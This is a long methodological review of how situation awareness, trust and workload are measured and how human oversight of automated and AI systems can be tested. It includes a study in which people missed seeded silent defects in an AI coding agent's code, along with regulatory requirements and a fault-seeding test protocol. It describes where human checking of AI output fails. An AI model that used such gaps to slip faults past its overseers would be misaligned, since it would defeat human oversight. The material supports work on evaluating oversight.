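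The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty. If 90% of people answered a question correctly, a right answer earned 0.1 points and a wrong one lost 0.9. They then averaged each score with those from the freezes immediately before and after it. This makes sense for reducing noise, because each averaged total uses 54 questions instead of 18, which cuts the sampling error from about 9 percentage points to 5. After they dropped the first and last freezes and lost some data, they had 300 scores for each level and for the total.

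Their direct models put features from all the sensors into one equation. Their fusion models made a separate prediction from each sensor, then averaged them, giving more weight to sensors whose predictions had fitted the training data well. If the prediction from EEG was 0.5 with a weight of 0.6, and the prediction from eye tracking was 0.2 with a weight of 0.4, the combined prediction would be 0.38.

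| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Fusion, six sensors | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Fusion, EEG and eye tracking | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding sensors did not always improve predictions. The direct model with all six sensors predicted the total score slightly less accurately than EEG alone, probably because the extra features made it more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

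The figure of 0.48 for two sensors is probably too favorable. Smith and colleagues chose EEG and eye tracking after seeing which sensors did best in cross-validation on the same data. They also left out one person who had no data from either sensor. The two-sensor model's errors were also slightly larger on average than the six-sensor model's (0.63 standard deviations against 0.60). These results suggest that the other four sensors add little to predictions of the total, but not that removing them improves the model.

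The differences between levels are also uncertain. The direct model could not predict comprehension, but the fusion model predicted it with a Q² of 0.29. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (Shen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) analyzed what appears to be the same dataset, but classified awareness as high or low instead of predicting a score. Its model beat simple guessing strategies for levels 1 and 2 and the total. For level 3, which the earlier direct model had predicted best, it did not significantly outperform always giving the same answer.

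A Q² of 0.41 means that the model's typical error is about 23% smaller than if it always guessed the average. If a system used such a model to flag the fifth of periods with the lowest predicted awareness, and the scores followed a normal distribution, about half of the flagged periods would really be among the lowest fifth, compared with 20% by chance. The other half would be false alarms. Smith and colleagues say of their direct models that the information in the signals is clear scientifically but may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

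### Can the test answers leak into the training data?

Smith and colleagues correctly kept the test data out of feature selection and fitting, but they included every participant in every fold. With about ten scores per person and five folds, a model usually trained on about eight of a person's scores before predicting the other two.

Averaging neighboring scores makes this problem more serious. The label for freeze 5 combines the scores from freezes 4, 5 and 6, and the label for freeze 6 combines those from 5, 6 and 7. The two labels therefore share two of their three scores, even if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data. The paper does not report how the researchers assigned each person's scores to folds. But each fold held only about two scores per person, so nearly every test label must have overlapped with at least one training label.

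Shared answers help a model only if it can match the test period to the right training periods, and bodily signals make this possible. Pupil size and alpha power differ consistently from person to person, so a model can use them to identify people. If lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variation in single-freeze scores and independent changes from freeze to freeze account for the other 80%, averaging three scores shrinks the 80 to about 27 and leaves the 20 unchanged. Differences between people then make up 20/47, or 43%, of the variation. A model that recognized each person and always predicted that person's average would have a Q² of about 0.43 without detecting any lapses. Smith and colleagues do not report how much their participants differed, so it is unclear how much their models relied on recognizing people.

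They also calculated the difficulty of each question from everyone's answers, including those in the test data. This almost certainly made little difference, because each question had about 74 answers on average, and one answer changes the difficulty by only slightly more than one percentage point.

To check that their results were not due to chance, Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores at random and repeated the whole analysis 50 times. No model built on shuffled scores did as well as the real ones, and the average Q² of the direct models fell to about −0.25. This is good evidence of a real relationship between the signals and the scores. But the test can't show whether the models detected changes in awareness or recognized people, because shuffling destroys both kinds of information. After shuffling, each participant no longer has a typical score for a model to learn, and neighboring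 periods no longer share answers.

A more revealing check would swap whole sets of scores between people, pairing Ana's signals with all of Ben's scores in their original order. A model that could identify Ana from her signals could still learn Ben's average from eight of his scores and use it to predict the other two. If Q² stayed high, the researchers would know that much of it did not depend on awareness.

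The more practical solution is to test on new people: train on 30 participants, predict the scores of the 31st, and repeat this for everyone. Recognizing someone doesn't help if none of their scores are in the training data. Smith and colleagues used a similar test to reject models that did much worse on left-out trials or people than on the data used to fit them. But they don't report the results, and they had already selected the features using data from the people they left out. Models built on shuffled scores also passed the test about three quarters of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that a model will work on someone new.

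If accuracy fell on new people, the model might still be detecting real changes. People's bodies may respond differently to the same loss of awareness, in which case a model would need to learn each person's pattern. Researchers could test for real changes by scoring how closely predictions follow changes in each person's own results, ignoring differences between people's averages.

### How much accuracy falls on new people

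Two studies from the University of Colorado Boulder report results for both known and new people. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness Using Unobtrusive Measures* (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), 15 people each docked a simulated spacecraft in 12 short trials. Before docking, an automated adviser recommended one of two voltage settings, and it was right in 75% of trials.

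The researchers used one behavioral measure each for trust, awareness and workload. They timed how long people took to confirm a voltage setting (trust), counted how often people correctly called out changes in fuel and distance (awareness), and recorded how long a signal light stayed on before people responded to it (workload). The labels came from questionnaires, with the TIAS for trust, SART for awareness and a ten-point rating for workload.

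*Multimodal Feature Selection to Unobtrusively Model Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Buchner, 2022) added heart, breathing and eye data from the same sessions. The table shows Q² for known people, whose other trials were in the training data, and for new people.

| Information given to the model | Trust, known people | Trust, new people | Awareness, known people | Awareness, new people |
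|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kintz and colleagues: actions | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus task information | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus personal background | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Buchner: actions and bodily signals | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus task information | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| The same, plus personal background | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

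Accuracy was lower for new people than for known people in all 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. The workload model with background information predicted people's ratings to within one point in 84% of trials for known people and 75% for new people.

The largest drop came when Kintz and colleagues added personal background to their awareness model. This raised Q² from 0.53 to 0.63 for known people but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.23 for new ones. The model used experience with aerospace displays, reaction time and handedness. Each is constant for a given person, so it can help a model identify individuals. Only one of the 15 participants was left-handed, so the handedness term described that person's scores and gave no information about left-handed people in general. If the model had been tested only on known people, the added background would have seemed to improve it.

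Even the figures for new people somewhat overstate accuracy. Buchner selected features using everyone's data and then favored the models that did best on left-out participants, so the people used to test the model had also influenced its selection. The trust model with a Q² of 0.63 used three background items: age, sleep quality and a questionnaire on complacency with automation. It covered only 13 people, because the researchers excluded two whose trust ratings barely changed. Three items unrelated to trust would explain, on average, 25% of the differences among 13 people's average scores by chance. Choosing the best three of seven items, as was possible here, would raise that figure.

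Bodily signals also added little once a model had the other information. Buchner's trust models that included task and background information performed about equally well whether they used people's actions, bodily signals or both. Breathing rate was the only bodily signal in her awareness model, and its effect was not statistically significant in the version with background information.

The awareness results also show how flaws in a label carry over to the model trained on it. In the study by Kintz and colleagues, adding task information raised Q² for new people from 0.01 to 0.51. That information included the difficulty setting, which the researchers varied by changing how strongly the spacecraft drifted. SART subtracts demand from the total, so a model given the difficulty setting can predict much of the score without any information about awareness. Correct callouts were almost useless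 for predicting SART, although someone who reports the fuel level at the right moment clearly knows it. The callouts may have measured awareness better than the SART ratings did, though imperfectly, because the researchers told participants to make them only when they were not busy.

### When 94% accuracy may mean very little

In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) report much higher accuracy for predicting trust in a self-driving car. They recorded heart rate, gaze and facial expressions from 31 people during two simulated drives of 11 to 12 minutes. Participants rated their trust 17 times on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the correct rating 94% of the time, while logistic regression, a simpler linear model, was right 26% of the time.

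The researchers turned 527 ratings into more than 400,000 training examples by interpolating linearly between successive ratings and taking a ten-second window of data every tenth of a second. That is about 800 windows for each actual rating. Neighboring windows share 9.9 of their ten seconds and have almost the same label.

Bhalla and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, but they do not say that they kept each person's windows in the same fold. If they assigned windows to folds at random, almost every test window had a near-duplicate in the training data, which a random forest can effectively memorize but logistic regression can't. They interpret the performance gap between simple and complex models as a sign that the body's response to trust is complicated, but memorization would produce the same gap.

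Their results for comfort add to the doubt about the trust predictions. People who trusted the car more reported much less discomfort, yet the best model predicted only 17% of the variation in comfort from the same signals. Signals that predicted trust almost perfectly should have predicted comfort better. Facial expressions contributed most to the trust predictions, although van Elburg and colleagues found that most people's faces did not change when they felt unsafe. The dataset is public, so other researchers can settle the matter by repeating the test on people whose data were not used to train the model.

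### What a system that adapts to its operator would need

Many of these researchers want machines to respond to their operators. Smith and colleagues suggest alerts for people who miss things, summaries for those who don't understand what they see, and predictive displays for those who can't anticipate what comes next. To choose between these, a system needs accurate predictions for each level of awareness, but these predictions are less accurate than those for the total score. The system would also need to know what the operator has missed, because a drone system can't work out which battery to point out from a low total score alone.

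Some systems respond differently depending on how far the operator's awareness has fallen. Smith and colleagues describe one that gives the operator more tasks when awareness slips, to keep them involved, but takes tasks away when awareness becomes critically low. If it classified a critical loss as minor, it would add tasks when it should remove them.

Predictions must also arrive in time. Smith and colleagues cleaned each EEG recording using the whole session, which a live system could not do. Each label covered three freezes, or about six minutes, including the period after the one the model was analyzing. A model trained on such labels may identify an operator who is having a bad few minutes, but this does not show that it can detect a ten-second lapse.

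A model can be fitted to each operator or built to work for everybody. When Kintz and colleagues gave each person an individual starting level, Q² for awareness in known people rose from 0.63 to 0.69, but Q² for trust fell from 0.55 to 0.39. Fitting more of the model to each person lowered both values, probably because 12 trials were too few. Every operator would therefore have to answer many probes or questionnaires before the system could work without them. In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, Richardson, Kintz and colleagues (2025) instead pursue a model that doesn't depend on who the operator is.

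Developers should also check that adding sensor data makes predictions more accurate than using only the data the system already records. A drone system, for example, records how many drones are flying, how many faults have occurred and how long the operator has been on duty. If a model using only those records predicts probe scores just as well, operators don't need to wear an EEG cap.

Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how accurate predictions must be to improve the joint performance of a person and machine. An experiment could answer this by giving half of the operators help whenever their own signals indicated low awareness, and giving the other half the same amount of help at times copied from someone else's session. If both groups caught equally many seeded faults, the predictions would have added nothing, though the help itself might be useful.

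## Do the measures agree with one another, and what follows if they do not?

A model that predicts probe scores is useful only if probe scores are a good measure of awareness. Researchers can check a measure by comparing it with other measures of the same thing, but these often disagree. For example, SART ratings mostly don't match probe scores, and the trust people report only weakly predicts who will depend on a machine. Some researchers conclude that particular measures are poor, while others doubt that situation awareness and trust are each a single thing that measures could agree on.

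### Three kinds of oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of measure in the same 36 people, who supervised an AI agent as it wrote short Python functions, such as one that totals a member's charges and refunds. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had an obvious defect in another and had a silent defect in the third. An obvious defect made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, but the researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

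The researchers logged prompts, edits, test runs and keystrokes. They recorded gaze with smart glasses, and heart and breathing measures with a Garmin watch. After each task, people rated their workload, how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the code met every requirement. The study did not measure situation awareness or trust as such. It measured oversight, which the researchers divided into three kinds:

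- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, taken from their ratings of thoroughness and confidence.
- Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements or running their own tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the seeded defect.

One person can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Suppose Ana reruns the example that came with the billing task, gets the right total and hands in the code with a confidence of 5 out of 5. If the example contained no refund, she has run a check and feels sure of the result, but has missed that the code ignores refunds.

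### Which measures followed success?

People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%), but their confidence was almost no guide to which ones. Their confidence ratings averaged about 4.25 out of 5 for resolved defects and 4.05 for unresolved ones. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks. When people rated themselves more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. People who usually gave high ratings did not check significantly more than people who usually gave low ones. If Ana usually gives herself a 3 and Ben a 5, a 4 may mean that Ana checked more carefully than usual and Ben less carefully.

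Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since finding a defect gives people good reason to think they checked thoroughly.

Time on task has a similar problem, because catching a defect itself makes a task longer. Tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, and people must have spent part of the extra five minutes fixing the code and testing the fix. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%, compared with 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, though some may have been waiting for the agent.

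The amount of checking was also a poor guide to how many defects people resolved. They went beyond the required automatic check in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, and average confidence hardly changed (4.17 and 4.09). Yet they resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Their checks had become better targeted, although practice may also have helped.

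The gaze results were contradictory. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect (147, compared with 167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more per minute on the task where they caught it. An alarm based on the pooled data would therefore have tended to flag the wrong task for these people. After Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for time on task and other differences, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether success went with more fixations per minute or fewer.

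None of the heart or breathing measures reliably differed between the three kinds of task, or between resolved and unresolved defects. With 28 resolved and 43 unresolved defects, a difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations or larger for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging over a whole task could also hide a reaction that lasted a few seconds. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the body does not respond when people find a defect, but it suggests that averages from a watch can't reliably identify the tasks in which people missed one.

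### Where the checking failed

The logs were most useful when the researchers stopped counting actions and asked whether each action could have exposed the defect. This let them sort the 43 unresolved defects by how far people got:

| How far people got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
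| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

A person who never tests a refund needs help choosing tests, while someone who tests one but accepts the wrong total it produces needs help interpreting results. Neither their confidence nor the final outcome would distinguish the two.

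These findings come from one kind of work, and each person had only two silent defects to catch. The defects differed greatly in difficulty. In the billing task, 9 of 12 people resolved the defect, but only 1 of 12 did in a scheduling task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The number of defects a person caught therefore depended heavily on which two they got. This makes the count a noisy measure of how well that person oversees an agent and weakens its correlation with any other measure.

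Skill also affects the outcome. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Some beginners may have paid close attention and still not known what to look for. The tasks were also short, while real coding agents can change thousands of lines at a time, so the miss rate and the way people check could be quite different at work.

Measures can disagree just because researchers take them at different moments. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people provided those 11 cases, and other totals in the paper imply one more success in one of the two groups, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if vigilance can fade this quickly, a rating at the end of a session may not match performance in the middle of it,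 even if both are accurate.

### Comparing two traits and two methods

A low correlation between two measures of awareness doesn't reveal which of them is at fault, or whether the methods have distorted both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a fuller comparison. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, drone operators rate their own awareness and trust, and an expert observer rates both as well:

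| | Awareness, self-rated | Trust, self-rated | Awareness, observer | Trust, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, self-rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Trust, self-rated | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Awareness, observer | **0.25** | 0.10 | (0.75) | |
| Trust, observer | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and they should be the highest in the table. The bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same trait, and they should be high if both methods work. They should at least exceed 0.10 and 0.05, the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and they do. They should also exceed 0.60 and 0.55, the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they are far lower.

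In this example, operators' ratings of their own awareness correlate more strongly with their ratings of their trust than with the observer's ratings of their awareness. Operators may tend to rate everything highly, and the observer may give high marks on both traits to anyone who looks calm. Unreliability explains little of the weak agreement, because correcting the 0.25 correlation for it gives only 0.25 / √(0.85 × 0.75) = 0.31. If the bold correlations had been around 0.65 and the others below 0.30, researchers would have good evidence that awareness and trust are distinct and that both methods capture them.

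A shared method can also make two scores correlate negatively. Suppose researchers measure an operator's awareness by the share of time she looks at the drones, and her trust by the share of time she looks elsewhere. The two scores always add up to 100%, so they will correlate at −1 regardless of her actual awareness or trust.

The main practical difficulty is sample size. With 36 people, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.53, and narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side takes roughly 340 people. Marsh et al. report that the matrix is still widely cited, and they extend it with latent correlations, which estimate what the correlations would be without measurement error.

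The coding experiment measured one trait, oversight, in several ways. To fill in a matrix, the researchers could also have measured trust in the agent, using both a rating and how often people accepted its code without reading it. They could then have tested whether confidence ratings were a poor guide because people rate everything favorably.

### What happened with workload

Researchers have compared measures of workload more thoroughly, and those don't agree well either. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, describe research in which workload ratings and signals from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In four simulation studies, harder tasks always raised the ratings and changed at least one physiological signal, but which signals changed depended on the task. Higher overall NASA-TLX scores were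 linked to poorer performance on only four of ten demanding tasks.

The measures may disagree partly because they capture different things. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (de Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) compares mental work with lifting a box. The force needed is the same for everyone, but how hard the lifting is depends on a person's fitness. A measure of the task's demands and a measure of the strain on the operator can therefore disagree even when both are correct.

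Matthews and colleagues think imperfect measurement explains part of the disagreement but not all of it. They consider two ways to respond. Researchers can treat a workload score operationally, judging it only by what it predicts. A lender can use a credit score this way, without believing that it measures a real property of the borrower. Or researchers can aim for representational measurement, in which the score corresponds to something real, as a length in meters does. That would probably mean replacing "workload" with several narrower concepts, each supported by its own evidence.

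### Are awareness and trust only labels?

The same choice underlies a long dispute about awareness and trust. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency with automation as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They thought researchers should focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

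Explaining an error as a loss of situation awareness can be circular. If investigators conclude that an operator missed a low battery because she had lost situation awareness, and their only evidence for the loss is that she missed the battery, they have described the error again without explaining it. Independent evidence avoids this problem. In the San Antonio crash, the camera recorded glances at the road that were too short for the driver to recognize a stopped car. But that explanation works just as well without the term "situation awareness", which is roughly what the critics recommend.

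Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of research supports awareness, workload and trust as useful concepts. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and ratings, and that all three are distinct from performance. The distinction matters for diagnosis because two operators can perform equally well under different workloads. Both might catch every fault among ten drones, one easily and the other at her limit. A workload measure could help predict which of them will start missing faults when an eleventh drone arrives.

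They also rejected the charge that no evidence could refute these concepts. Claims that use a definition of awareness can be false, even though the definition itself, like a definition of "traffic jam", can't be. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that operators with higher probe scores catch more seeded faults.

The argument resumed with de Winter and Eisma (2024) in *Ergonomics & Human factors*. They saw nothing wrong with testing whether an operator understands a situation, but objected that researchers then treat the result as a measure of a psychological entity that is more coherent and predictive than the evidence supports.

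In their reply, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cited the inflated average correlation of 0.46 between awareness and performance from Endsley's own review. They also objected that analyses with lower averages ignore which part of awareness should affect which part of performance. This objection is reasonable, because knowing the battery levels should help an operator bring every drone home but may not help her find targets, and averaging the two correlations would hide the first link. However, researchers need to specify the links they expect before they see the data, or they can explain away any weak correlation afterwards.

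de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, accept that awareness measures predict performance, with an average correlation of 0.26. They point out that almost any self-rating, including one of self-confidence, correlates with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. Predicting performance is therefore not enough to establish that a measure captures awareness in particular. They want researchers to use multitrait-multimethod studies or statistical models to find out how low awareness differs from being distracted, being forgetful or believing one could have done better.

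### What disagreement shows

Disagreement between measures is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem. Measures could disagree because awareness is not a single thing, but noisy scores, shared methods and different timing can cause disagreement even if awareness is real. All three may have affected the coding experiment.

How serious a disagreement is for defenders of the concepts depends on which measures disagree. A modest correlation between awareness and performance is not a problem for them, because they regard the two as distinct. A disagreement between two measures of awareness is harder to explain, because both should measure the same thing. Defenders can say that SART measures confidence instead of awareness, and there is independent evidence for that. But if they dismissed every measure that disagreed with probes as a measure of something else, no result could count against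 the concept, and Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of it would be right.

The coding experiment partly supports both sides. The researchers produced the table of failures by breaking "oversight" into specific steps they could observe, much as the critics recommend. But the counts of 28 successes and 43 failures would not have revealed on their own that five people had the evidence in front of them and misread it. To explain those five cases, researchers have to refer to what people understood, whether or not they call it situation awareness.

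Evaluators who take the operational view can avoid much of the dispute. They can use a SAGAT score because it predicts missed faults, without deciding what awareness is. But they should then report it as a SAGAT score, and they can't assume a display that improves that score would also improve SART ratings or gaze measures.

### Awareness spread across people and machines

Other researchers think that measures of individuals leave out much of what matters. Rogers and Ellis (1994), in *Distributed Cognition*, argued that even work that seems individual often draws on a network of individual, social and organizational factors. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others have applied similar thinking to situation awareness. In their account, called distributed situation awareness, awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays, and depends on how information passes between them.

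An operator of ten drones who can't say how much charge any of them has would get a low score on a SAGAT probe about battery levels. But she may not need to know if the software tracks every battery and reliably warns her in time to bring a drone home. Her low score would then be compatible with a successful mission, because the probe measures only her awareness, while the mission's outcome also depends on the software.

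The same approach can locate failures that no individual score would reveal. In the coding experiment, one participant reported running the test cases and automatic checks and assuming that the code was right when both passed. Others asked the agent to check its own work. They all relied on another part of the system to check whether the code met the requirements, but no part of the system checked this.

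There are also good objections to this view. Describing the operator and a battery monitor as two parts of one awareness can hide an important difference, because the monitor stores a number but doesn't understand that a drone is about to fall on a crowd. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) criticizes the broader habit of treating people as components of work systems. When an operator is there to catch what the software misses, her own knowledge still matters, because the software can't warn her about a fault it hasn't detected.

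de Winter and Eisma warn that in systems thinking everything can end up related to everything else, with nothing left to test. Evaluators can avoid this by writing down beforehand which information has to reach whom, and by when. They could then disable the battery warning in a simulator without telling the operator. If she notices the falling charge in time, the system has a second way to catch the problem. If she doesn't, its awareness of the batteries depended entirely on the warning.

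## How should the measures be combined to evaluate human oversight?

Measures of awareness and trust often disagree, so evaluators need to decide before a test which measure will answer their main question and what the others are for. That question is usually whether operators notice a machine's faults and correct them in time to prevent harm. The most direct way to answer it is to introduce faults deliberately and count how many the operators correct. Probes, trust ratings and logs can help explain why operators missed a fault, but they can't replace this count. Evaluators also need to count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who grounded every drone would get a perfect count even if they couldn't tell which drones were faulty.

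### What laws and testing guidance ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what a system's provider must enable overseers to do but specifies no measure or pass mark, so the tests in this table are suggestions.

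| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Ask where it is likely to fail, and seed faults |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Measure how often they accept wrong outputs |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what particular outputs mean |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Count the wrong outputs they override and the right ones they leave alone |
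| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Time them from the start of a fault to a safe stop |

The requirement on over-reliance is weak as written, because an operator could explain the tendency and still accept every wrong classification. Evaluators should therefore test what operators do as well as what they know.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The EU postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. A system that meets a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's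 *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

Article 14 will not apply directly to some products. The amending regulation, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), omits Article 14 from the provisions that cover products in Section B of Annex I. That section included cars and civil aircraft when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, so evaluators of a hands-free car would need to look to vehicle law instead.

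*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have had training, whether anyone has told them about overtrust and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but the auditor can end up approving oversight that doesn't work. An auditor can instead watch overseers at work and record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions. That takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

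Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests of people, for example by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The Ford in the San Antonio crash had a driver monitor, attention alerts and a working brake pedal, and its driver still didn't brake. For systems whose failures can kill, evaluators should therefore test people even when the system passes every item on the checklist. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it afterwards. Writing down a pass mark before the test reduces that risk.

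US defense testers have faced a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, describes testing in areas such as calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. That statement does not specify what score would count as calibrated. Green and colleagues reported in 2023 that operational testing, the final round before a system enters service, had no single standard method or metric for situation awareness, even though "maintaining or improving" it was a common requirement. Their report predates *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which provides procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

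Green and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the system's purpose. If designers intend a system to improve awareness, its requirements should specify which level of awareness will improve and how. Testers should then use objective measures to compare operators using the new system with those using the old one. If a system might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it, they think well-tested self-ratings may be enough. That standard is too lenient when the operator has to catch the system's faults, because self-ratings mostly don't match what operators know.

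Nuclear power has a more developed practice. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a new control-room design, it expects the designers to have crews handle simulated accidents and equipment failures, a step called integrated system validation. Its review guidance, NUREG-0711, covers plant behavior, crew performance, situation awareness and workload. The guidance separates pass/fail measures, which determine whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the results. This distinction is useful for anyone testing oversight, but designers have to set and justify the criteria themselves, so nuclear power has no universal pass mark for awareness either.

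### A framework for effective oversight

A pass/fail measure needs a definition of success. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a demanding standard because operators can also cause harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drone flights develop a fault that would cost $100,000 if nobody intervened. Operators who correct 65% of the faults save $650,000 on average. If they also abort 5% of the 990 fault-free flights, at a cost of $4,000 each, they lose about $198,000 of that saving.

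Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. In error detection, the person has to notice when the machine is behaving inadequately and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and machine together perform better than either would alone. A test of one form is poor evidence about another. For example, a driver who takes the wheel promptly whenever the car signals may still fail to notice a stopped vehicle that the car hasn't detected.

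The framework also lists preconditions for success, which evaluators can turn into questions about each missed fault:

- Was the necessary information available to the operator in time?
- Did the operator notice it?
- Did the operator interpret it correctly?
- Did the operator have the skill, authority and willingness to act?
- Was there an intervention that could still work?

Oversight also involves people other than the operator. Engineers may look for patterns across thousands of flights, and compliance staff may require changes to the system. A test of drone operators doesn't cover this work, but evaluators can test part of it by planting a fault, having several operators report it, and checking whether the reports reach someone who can fix the software.

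Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template helps people spot problems in a written analysis, but it is still unknown whether organizations that use it prevent more harm.

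### From a claim to a test

A claim about human oversight should specify the people, the workload, the faults and the result that would prove it wrong. For example, a study could test the claim that trained operators supervising ten drones will correct at least 80% of four specified faults within set time limits, and will intervene unnecessarily in no more than 10% of fault-free runs. This is better than claiming that "operators can safely supervise the drones", which is too vague to test.

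Evaluators should base the pass mark on the consequences of failure. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 flights and the operating company can tolerate one uncorrected fault in 10,000 flights, operators need to correct at least 90% of these faults. If there is no agreement on a tolerable rate, evaluators can require the new system to do at least as well as the one it replaces.

Evaluators can draw the list of faults from accident reports, engineers' knowledge of the machine's limits and interviews with experienced operators. The list should include silent faults, which trigger no alarm, because only a person can catch them. In the experiment with the coding agent, people left most such defects uncorrected. Each fault needs a time limit, which runs from when the first clue becomes visible until harm is unavoidable. Before the test, evaluators should check that an expert who knows about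 the fault can find it on the display. If the expert can't, the test would only confirm that the display is inadequate.

During the test, faults should appear at unpredictable times and in a different order for each operator, and some runs should contain none. Evaluators should use a simulator or an isolated copy of the software unless they can guarantee that a missed fault will do no damage. They should record separately whether the operator noticed the fault, chose the right response and finished it in time, because an operator may notice that a drone's battery is low but call back the wrong drone.

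The other measures help explain why operators missed faults. Evaluators can end each run when the time limit expires, blank the screens and ask SAGAT questions about the fault and several unrelated topics. These questions come too late to help the operator catch that fault, but the topics should still vary from run to run.

Operators should give short trust ratings before each run and again at the end, including in runs without faults. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that a single question is quick enough to use mid-mission and lets one person rate each of several machines separately. People may answer according to their own definitions of trust, but comparing each rating with the same person's earlier ones reduces this problem. To check calibration, evaluators should ask operators what percentage of cases they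 expect the machine to get right in the current conditions.

Logs can add a record of what operators checked and which outputs they accepted or overrode. Ficke and colleagues describe a simulated military escort task in which frequent overrides indicated too little trust and rare overrides indicated too much. Override counts don't account for how often the machine was right, so over-reliance and under-reliance rates are a better summary.

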